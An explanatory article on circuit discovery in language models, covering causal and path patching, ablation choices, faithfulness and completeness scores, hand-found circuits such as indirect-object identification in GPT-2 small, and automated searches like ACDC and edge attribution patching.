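# Circuit discovery and causal patching in language models: how mechanistic claims are tested, and whether they help to change behaviour

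## What a circuit claim says and how patching tests it

Circuit discovery is the search for the small part of a neural network, called a circuit, that produces a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. In a language model, the behaviour might be finishing a sentence with the right name or adding two numbers. Researchers test whether they have found the circuit mostly by causal patching, which many papers call activation patching. They run the model on one input, replace an internal signal with the value it had on a different input, and measure how much the output changes.

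Some researchers look for circuits to explain how a model works. Others hope to find the part of a model that produces a falsehood or an unsafe answer and repair it without changing the rest. The two aims are easy to confuse because both involve changing something inside a running model. A patch that shifts the output on a pair of test sentences is evidence about where a computation happens. Much of the argument over circuits is about a separate question, whether such a patch also offers a way to improve the model's behaviour.

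### The transformer as a graph

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model used for much of the early work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

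The idea of looking for circuits in such a network came from work on vision. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1. They proposed that its basic units are features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers its neurons output for a given input), each standing for one thing, such as a curve or a dog's head. They defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them across layers. They found a car detector assembled from detectors for wheels and windows. They also found that the strong positive weights from an early curve detector to a later one lay along the shape of the curve. *Zoom In* presented these ideas as deliberately speculative.

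*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended the programme to transformers, starting with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLP blocks. Its account is based on the residual stream, a vector at each token position that is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every head and MLP block reads from this vector and adds its output back to it. A head's output in layer 2 therefore stays in the sum at layer 9 unless something in between cancels it, and a component can feed any later component, not only the next one.

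The heads within a layer are also separable, though this isn't obvious from the standard formula, which stacks the heads' results r₁, r₂, … and multiplies the stack by one large matrix W. Splitting W into one block per head turns the product into W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …, a sum with one term per head. A researcher can therefore replace one head's term without changing the others in that layer.

In this graph, the nodes are the model's attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from one component to a later one that reads its output. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of a few components and the edges between them, that is thought to produce one behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this picture in *Interpretability in the Wild* to work out a circuit in GPT-2 small. They noted that it is coarser than the picture used for vision models, since a whole head may carry several features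 at once. The word "circuit" also has a less fixed meaning than phrases like "the circuit for this task" suggest. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they accept that what counts as one depends on how researchers draw the graph, pick the edges and score the result. When they ran the same search repeatedly on one copying task, they got different subgraphs that appeared to carry out the same computation.

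### One patch, worked through

Patching requires two similar prompts with different right answers. For example, the right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Changing one word gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right continuation becomes "John". The prompt that elicits the behaviour under study is called the clean prompt, and the altered one is called the corrupted prompt. Both have the same length, grammar and setting, and they differ only in who gives the drink.

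The output measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", taken in that order whichever prompt is running. The experiment then needs three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the output of every component. Suppose the logit difference is 4, so that the model clearly favours "Mary".
2. Run the corrupted prompt. Suppose the logit difference is −2, so that the model favours "John".
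3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with the value saved from the clean run, and let all later layers compute as usual. Suppose the logit difference is now 2.5.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put such results on a common scale, following Wang and colleagues:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

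With the numbers above, the score is (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, so swapping in one head's output recovers three quarters of the gap between the two prompts. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Scores can also be negative, since some heads push the model away from the right answer. The researcher repeats the third run for each of the 144 heads and looks for the few whose scores stand out.

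The scores need not add up to 1. A head in layer 10 computed its clean output from the clean outputs of everything before it, so patching that head also brings in whatever earlier heads contributed to it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress this point in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They also warn that the score can mislead, because the corrupted run strongly favours "John" and a patch that merely damages the model will tend to lower the logit for that wrong answer. If the damage left the two names level, the logit difference would be 0 and the score 2 / 6, or about 0.33, even though the patch had carried no information about Mary. They recommend looking at the two logits separately.

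They still trust the logit difference more than the alternatives, because components add to the residual stream and so contribute roughly additively to logits. Their effect on probabilities is less consistent, since adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Zhang and Nanda studied two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's logit, and found that patching missed one of them when they measured its effect by probability. The corrupted prompt had already reduced that name's probability to 0.03, which left almost no room for a further fall.

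What a patch can find also depends on the prompt pair. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" highlights components that deal with the landmark, while using the Italian version of the sentence highlights those that track the language. Neither patch reveals components that both prompts need, such as any that register that the answer should be a place. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on sentences where one named person gives something to another, changing the second mention of the giver revealed only one of the three heads that copy the answer into the output. When they changed the two earlier names instead, almost every technique they tried found all three. A low score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the two prompts have in common.

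### Two directions, two different answers

The patch above, which put a clean activation into the corrupted run, is called denoising. It tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse procedure, noising, puts the corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Here, "sufficient" means sufficient given everything the corrupted prompt still supplies, including the grammar and the list of names, and "necessary" means necessary while the rest of the model runs as before.

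The two directions can give opposite verdicts on the same head. Imagine that two heads each detect the right name and that a later component needs to hear from only one of them. Corrupt one head in the clean run and nothing happens, because its partner still does the job. Restore one head in the corrupted run and the behaviour comes back completely. Now imagine instead that the later component needs both heads. Corrupting either one destroys the behaviour, and restoring either one alone achieves nothing. With the logit differences used before:

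| How the two heads combine | Clean run, one head corrupted | Corrupted run, one head restored |
|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices (OR) | 4, no change | 4, fully restored |
| Both heads are needed (AND) | −2, behaviour lost | −2, no change |

A researcher who only corrupts clean runs would conclude that neither head in the OR case matters. An appendix to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) contains a minimal example of this failure. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, equals 1 if x or y or both are 1, and 0 if both are 0. When this expression was built into a one-layer transformer with two heads, none of the three search methods studied identified both inputs. A corollary in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to circuits in general: noising, which most discovery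 methods rely on, cannot recover complete OR gates, and denoising cannot recover complete AND gates.

Real models do contain something close to OR gates. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small, other heads compensated, a tendency researchers call self-repair. Such compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of what the removed part had contributed, leaving about 30% of the effect visible.

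AND gates make the other kind of experiment, in which a component is restored, easy to misread. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, treats an unchanged output after such a patch as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere. The lower right cell of the table is a counterexample, where the head carries the information but restoring it doesn't change the output because its partner is still corrupted.

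Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show that a restoring patch can miss much of a circuit. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, since the behaviour needs all of them. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the results of everything upstream and is enough to restore the answer. In their terms, a successful restoration has found a cross-section of the circuit, a place through which all the relevant information passes, and this may be just one of the circuit's many components.

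### What to put in a component's place

Ablating a component means removing its contribution, and the researcher has to choose what replaces its output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts. Resampling ablation replaces it with its value from another prompt, which is the same operation as noising with a corrupted prompt.

A made-up example shows why the choice of replacement value matters. Suppose that, along a direction that later layers use, a head's output is 9 when the answer is the first name in the sentence and 11 when it is the second. Only the difference of 2 carries information about the answer. Zero ablation shifts the output by about 10, to a value that no prompt produces, and later components that depend on a value near 10 may fail for that reason alone. Mean ablation sets the output to 10, which removes the information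 about the answer but keeps the output near its usual value. Resampling from a prompt with the other answer changes 9 to 11, so later layers receive the wrong information, but as a value they normally handle.

Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, so they replaced activations with their means instead. A mean removes only the information that varies across the prompts being averaged. If they had averaged over sentences that all repeat a name, the ablation would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which the task depends on. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

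The best evidence that such details change conclusions comes from Zhang and Nanda, who compared two ways of making the corrupted run. One adds random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, and the other swaps those tokens for similar ones, as in the Mary and John pair. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16, which earlier work had interpreted as the place where the model recalls facts. With token swaps, the peak was barely noticeable. On the name task, the two methods identified different heads. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model's internal signals outside the range that occurred in training. On clean prompts, the name-copying heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, but under noise they gave the two names nearly equal attention, 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda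 call this evidence tentative. They extend the concern to ablations in general, but they did not compare zero, mean and resampling ablation with one another. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend matched prompts over zeros and means in most situations, partly because matched prompts tend to keep the model closer to its normal range.

The decision matters most when ablation covers nearly the whole model, as it does when researchers score a finished circuit. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) that of the circuit alone. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where a smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. Their circuit had a gap of 0.46 against a full-model value of 3.56, so it kept 87% of the full model's performance.

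Percentages of this sort depend on the scale used. Suppose that a circuit reaches a logit difference of 2.5 where the full model reaches 4. The simple ratio is 62.5%, but the same circuit scores 75% on the scale from the patching example, where the corrupted run's −2 counts as zero. The kind of ablation can matter more than the scale. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite earlier work by Miller and colleagues in which switching the ablation method reversed the ranking of discovery methods. The score also depends on which connections are left running. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the search did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this practice inflated a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points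 compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Even a perfect faithfulness score does not rule out the OR problem. If a model runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one, either one alone will reproduce the full behaviour, and a researcher who has found one cannot tell from the score that the other exists.

### Taking part, being understood, being useful

Suppose the head from the worked example passes in both directions, so that restoring it recovers 0.75 of the gap and corrupting it in the clean run breaks the behaviour. That is good evidence that the head helps choose between the two names on prompts like these, but it doesn't show how. The head might copy the name itself, or it might pass the position of the repeated name to a later head that does the copying, and both could produce the same score. The score also doesn't show where the model stores the information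 it uses. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), activation patching gives evidence of where information becomes effective during a run, for instance at a bottleneck or a routing point, but evidence about its source has to come from the parameters.

A researcher who claims to know what a component computes has to name the function and check predictions that the patching score does not already imply. Olah and colleagues ran a demanding test of this kind on curve detectors. They wrote down the algorithm they believed the network used, set all the weights of a fresh copy by hand to carry it out, and found that the result closely resembled the original detectors. Tests this demanding are rare for language models. Path patching is a more modest test. It changes what one component passes to one other component and leaves the first component's other effects alone, which shows whether a head acts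 on the output directly or only through a second head.

A separate claim is that changing the component would produce a wanted result without side effects. A patching experiment is a poor guide to this. The patched activation comes from a run in which the model already favoured the desired answer, and someone trying to correct a model in use has no such run. The change must also work on sentences unlike the test pair, and it may disturb other tasks that the same component serves. A test of this claim therefore has to measure the wanted behaviour on new inputs, measure what else has changed, and compare the result with what a better prompt or ordinary fine-tuning would have achieved. Success would not prove the other claims, since fine-tuning often changes behaviour without anyone knowing which components are involved.

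This last property is usually called actionability, the extent to which a finding about a model's internals guides decisions or interventions outside interpretability research. The definition follows *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), who count only actions that people would not have taken without the finding. They list Wang and colleagues' circuit among the works that recommend no specific action, but still consider such exploratory work imperative for the field.

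## Circuits worked out by hand

Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand. They chose one narrow behaviour, patched components to see which mattered, and used each result to plan the next experiment. The best-known example is Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. Two earlier studies had shown how to measure what passes through a single part of a model.

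### Locating gender bias and factual recall

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed their method from causal inference. In a textbook example, a drug gives patients headaches, and some of them take aspirin, which also affects their illness. Part of the drug's effect on the illness is therefore indirect, through the aspirin, and the rest is direct. Vig and colleagues treated a language model's attention heads and neurons like the aspirin, as intermediates that can carry part of the input's effect on the output.

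In their worked example, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is 31.5 / 2.4, or 13.1. The total effect of the swap is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6. To find a component's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set only that component to the value it takes when the word is "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the component at its "nurse" value. Later papers measure the indirect effect by activation patching.

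The experiments on attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the continuation "was caring", which fits the stereotype of the nurse, with "was screaming", which fits the farmer, and then changed "she" to "he". In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them, and the first six heads that the search selected came from layers 4 and 5. On the "nurse said" prompts, about 4% of the neurons were enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them. In a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads.

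These figures make the effect look more concentrated than it is. Many of the remaining heads reduced the effect, so a few well-chosen heads can match the net total for all 144 even though the others also have effects. Measuring neurons one at a time was also misleading. In GPT-2 small, the effects of individual neurons added up to 4.0, but intervening on all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Part of this gap probably arises because changes to a ratio multiply. Two neurons that each triple the ratio have an effect of 2 each, but together they multiply it by nine, which is an effect of 8.

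In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where a model recalls a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a denoising experiment. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its internal states. Then they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") and ran the model again, which made the right answer less likely. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring a single state, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. They then plotted how much of the right answer's probability each restoration recovered, which showed the tokens and layers where clean information helps.

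Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. The map had another peak in the last layers at the final token, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. At the earlier site, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues also restored a state while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers largely kept it. Doing the same with attention outputs did not produce this pattern.

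Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in the subject's name and produce facts about it, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt. They then edited facts by changing the weights of one such block. They reported that their map of which layers mattered held up under different noise settings. But when Zhang and Nanda swapped tokens instead of adding noise, the peak in the middle layers nearly vanished, so the map is weaker evidence about where a fact is stored than it first seemed.

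### Tracing the indirect object

Wang and colleagues wanted to know which heads matter and which heads feed which. Their task was indirect object identification (IOI). In the earlier example ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"), "John" is the subject and "Mary" the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Such figures depend on the prompts and the scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later audit of the same model, reports 79.7% accuracy on the task.

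Their main tool was path patching, which isolates what one head (the sender) passes to a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the model's final output or an input to another head. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a second sentence that has the same template but three unrelated names. Save the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again. Give the sender its value from the second sentence and hold every other head at its original value, so that the change cannot travel through another head. Let the MLP blocks recompute.
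3. Save the value that the receiver takes under these conditions.
4. Run the original sentence once more, overwrite only the receiver with the saved value, and let everything after it compute as usual.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model. A large drop means that the model relies on this path.

Wang and colleagues averaged each test over more than 200 sentence pairs and worked backwards from the output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they called name movers, did most to raise the right name's score. From the end of the sentence, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and they appeared to copy whatever they attended to. To check this, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through the heads' weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average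 head. Two more heads attended to the same name but lowered its score.

The next step was to find out why the name movers choose "Mary" over "John". A head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector at its own position with key vectors at earlier positions. Path patching into the name movers' queries turned up four heads, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), which attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from the first. They send two signals, one about the name to avoid and one about the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences in which only one signal had changed. If each signal counts as +1 when intact and −1 when reversed, their results fit a simple sum:

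logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

With both signals intact, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. Reversing only the position signal gives −1.32, against a measured −0.99, and makes "John" the model's more likely answer. The heads therefore work mainly by indicating a position in the sentence.

One step earlier in the circuit, the position signal comes from heads that are active at the second "John". Some attend to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, here "went". When Wang and colleagues patched in a changed position from both groups, the drop was at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the name but kept its position, it was less than 8%.

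The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers away from "John" |
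| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over the copying when the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they removed all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads, the last class in the circuit, had taken over. The negative heads had also become less negative, and one of them now helped the right answer. The choice of eight backup heads was partly arbitrary. Wang and colleagues kept those that had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other class. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers, and two of the others copy both names equally. Wang and colleagues guessed that the redundancy comes from dropout, which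 randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they did not test this.

### How the circuit did on its own tests

Wang and colleagues measured a faithfulness gap of 0.46 for their circuit of 26 heads. They also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative heads, and its gap was only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be better, even though it omits heads known to affect the output.

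Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M. The incompleteness score is |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|, where F is again the average logit difference, and it should be small for every K inside the circuit. If K is the set of name movers, for instance, the full model can still do the task using its backup heads, but a circuit without backup heads fails, so the score is large. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so they could only sample them. The scores stayed small when they removed random sets or whole classes. When they built up K head by head to make the score as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The sets with the highest scores mixed heads from several classes and could not be interpreted, so although the circuit is missing something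 the model uses, the test shows little about what that is.

The circuit did pass the minimality test, which measures whether each head matters once some other set of heads has been removed. The threshold was low, at about 1% of the original logit difference. With other heads already removed, removing one induction head cut the logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97, and removing one backup head cut it from 0.45 to 0.41.

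All these scores were measured with the MLP blocks intact, because the study covered only attention heads. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little harm. Removing all of them except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the circuit depends on MLP computation that it does not include.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by looking for the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. They tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the part that introduces the two people and the part about the gift. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.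 They also observed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these passages, which their analysis did not cover.

### Comparing years

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) applied path patching to a task that depends mainly on the MLP blocks. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. They measured the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones, and the model scored 81.7%. In the corrupted prompts, the start year ended in 01, which makes almost any end year valid.

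Working back from the output, they found that the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 contribute most and that seven heads pass them the start year. When they fed corrupted prompts to everything outside this circuit, the score was still 72.7%, a recovery they put at 89.5%. When they corrupted the circuit instead, the score fell to −36.6%.

The logit lens shows which tokens a component's output favours by multiplying that output by the model's final weight matrix. In this circuit, the heads favour the start year itself, the MLP blocks in layers 9 and 10 favour every later year, and the block in layer 11 favours roughly the next 50 years. No single neuron in layer 10's block computes the comparison, but the ten most important ones together compute a rough version of it.

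It is less clear how the blocks make the comparison. Hanna and colleagues could not tell whether the circuit does something like arithmetic or looks up memorised comparisons. The model's internal vectors for the start years fall into numerical order when plotted in two dimensions, which could explain the comparison, but removing those dimensions barely changed the score. Even removing all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output only lowered the score to 64.7%.

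The circuit carried over to some other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance on a rephrased sentence about when an event started and ended, and 88.9% on one about a range of prices. On a list of rising years it recovered only 67.8%, until Hanna and colleagues added one more MLP block and two heads. The circuit also explains a mistake. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model uses the same components to predict years after 1732, when it should predict earlier ones. This finding is more informative than a high recovery score because it explains an error outside the template used to find the circuit. But on prompts like "1732 is smaller than 17", which the circuit could have solved, the model used other components and just repeated the 32.

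### An attempt on a large model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. It picked the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing. On six topics where Chinchilla did well, the paper examined how the model gets from the right answer to the right letter, but not how it finds the right answer.

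Lieberum and colleagues first measured every component's direct effect in a single run, without patching each one separately, which was possible because a model's logits are close to a sum of its components' contributions. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) made up 80% of the total positive direct effect, and patching all 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance. When components were patched one at a time, the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, for which the researchers had no satisfying explanation. A head in layer 24 had a large total effect because it supplies information to later heads.

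Some of the 45 components were heads that attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. On ordinary questions, Lieberum and colleagues could reduce the vectors that determine this attention to three dimensions without loss of performance, and those dimensions seemed to encode an item's place in a list. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this account only partly explained the heads' behaviour. The methods for finding components therefore worked in a model nearly 600 times the size of GPT-2 small, but the explanation of what those components compute was less reliable. The 45 components are also only the last stage of the circuit, and the evidence on earlier stages was preliminary.

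### Changed prompts and other models

Later work on the indirect-object circuit has given mixed results. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium and found that a small set of heads again drove the output directly, but some of them did not attend to the two names. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite more encouraging work by Tigges and colleagues, who found consistent circuits for the task across several sizes of Pythia, another family of models. They also cite uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who showed that the circuit can fail systematically on ordinary inputs, and an average faithfulness of 87% can hide such failures.

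Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote seven variants of the task, varying features such as the number of people, the grammar, and whether the sentences used names or single letters. They used an automated search to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on another variant's sentences. They compared 21 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each circuit worked on the other variant's sentences in only 3 pairs, none of them among the seven tested in GPT-2 small. In 14 pairs only one circuit transferred, and in 4 pairs neither did.

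An automated search chose these circuits, so the result does not directly test Wang and colleagues' 26 heads. A search can also return different connections for the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found when they varied how common the words in a copying task were. The circuits they found still worked on one another's inputs, but many of those that Rai and colleagues compared did not. To show that a model handles two kinds of sentence differently, failure to transfer is stronger evidence than a difference in connections. If only one of two circuits transfers, the evidence is ambiguous, because one mechanism might contain the other or the two might only overlap.

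A circuit can score well on a mixed set of prompts even if the prompts do not share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues ran one search on an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 matches the full model. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the circuit from the mixed set had combined two mechanisms. Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates, and their account could hide a similar mixture. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which circuits for individual indirect-object prompts fell into distinct families.

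The hand-made account remains unusually easy to check because it names particular heads and assigns each a job. Another researcher can test whether a given head copies names or whether blocking a given path has the reported effect. The claims cover only one model and one set of templates. The faithfulness score and the detailed description don't rule out other accounts that would fit, and the completeness test showed that this one leaves something out.

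Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. Testing every head in GPT-2 small as a sender to one receiver, over 200 sentence pairs, means 28,800 comparisons, and each newly found class of heads becomes the receiver for another round. A computer can handle that for a small model. Designing a separate experiment for each class takes longer, such as altering sentences to separate the position signal from the name signal. Wang and colleagues skipped several checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time.

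## Automated searches for circuits

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges if each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs. Patching every edge over 200 prompt pairs would take 6.4 million runs of the model. Larger models would need many more, because every component can feed every later one. These runs would still test the edges only one at a time. Arora, Acharya and colleagues note in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) that a complete account of how n components act together needs 2ⁿ runs, which is more than a million for 20 components.

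Automated methods find a circuit with far fewer runs, but they handle only one stage of the work. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, writes the prompt pairs, picks the output measure, and decides whether the graph's nodes should be whole attention heads or smaller components.

### Pruning from the output backwards

Conmy and colleagues introduced Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It works backwards from the output, as researchers had done by hand:

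1. Start with the whole graph, and save every component's output on the corrupted prompts.
2. Go to the output node and pick one edge that enters it. Run the clean prompts with the corrupted value on that edge and on every edge removed so far.
3. Measure how far the predictions now are from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
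4. If removing the edge raised the divergence by less than a threshold τ, leave it out for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat for the other edges into that node, then for the next node back, until no nodes remain.

With τ at 0.01 and a current divergence of 0.20, ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.205, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.23. Each test builds on the earlier removals, so small increases can add up, and the order of the tests can matter. In an OR gate, ACDC removes whichever input edge it tests first and then keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues found one task on which the order changed their results.

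On the task of comparing years, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, it could recover a circuit containing only heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit, but it tended to miss the negative name movers when the search was set to preserve a high logit difference, because removing those heads raises it. When the search used KL divergence instead, it kept them only at very small thresholds.

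The choice of measure had a large effect elsewhere too. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separated the edges of hand-made circuits from other edges, with 1 as perfect agreement. On the indirect-object task, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with logit difference. On the year-comparison task, it scored 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with logit difference. The hand-made circuits are an imperfect reference, since they may include edges that don't matter and omit some that do.

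ACDC is also slow, because it makes a real patch for every edge it tests. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) ran it on ten behaviours in GPT-2 small, which took between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes per behaviour.

### Estimating every patch from gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch without making it. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes when an activation changes slightly:

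estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

If an activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is −0.4, the estimate is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. For a vector, the researcher does this for each entry and adds up the results. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes supply the activations on the two prompts, and the backward pass computes the gradients for all components at once.

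Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to edges and called this edge attribution patching (EAP). They score an edge from one component to another by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. Because that input is a sum of the senders' outputs, the same gradient works for every edge into the receiver. They rank edges by the absolute value of these scores, so an edge that lowers the right answer's score can also rank highly, and keep the top k.

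Edge attribution patching (EAP) can't use KL divergence from the original model's output as its measure. Before any patching, that divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific measures, such as the logit difference.

The estimate also fails when the output has levelled off. Let the output be min(x, 1), which rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays there. Suppose x is 3 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching changes the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the curve is flat at x = 3, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate is −3 × 0 = 0. The method would discard a component that controls the whole output. The estimate can also be too large. If x is 0.5 on the clean run and 3 on the corrupted one, the true effect is 0.5, but the gradient is 1 and the estimate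 is 2.5.

Averaging the gradient along the path between the two values corrects both errors. Between x = 0 and x = 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1/3. Multiplying this by the change in x, −3, gives the true effect, −1. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, approximates this average by taking the gradient at m evenly spaced points, so some error remains. In the example, five points give −0.6 and ten give −0.9.

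The average can also give nonzero scores to components that a single patch would miss. The OR expression from the earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), equals min(x + y, 1). If both inputs are 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted one, patching either alone changes nothing, and the gradient at the clean values is zero. But if both inputs move along the path together, the gradient is 1 for half of the path, and each input gets a score of −0.5. These scores are more useful for a search than the true effects of patching each input alone, which are both zero.

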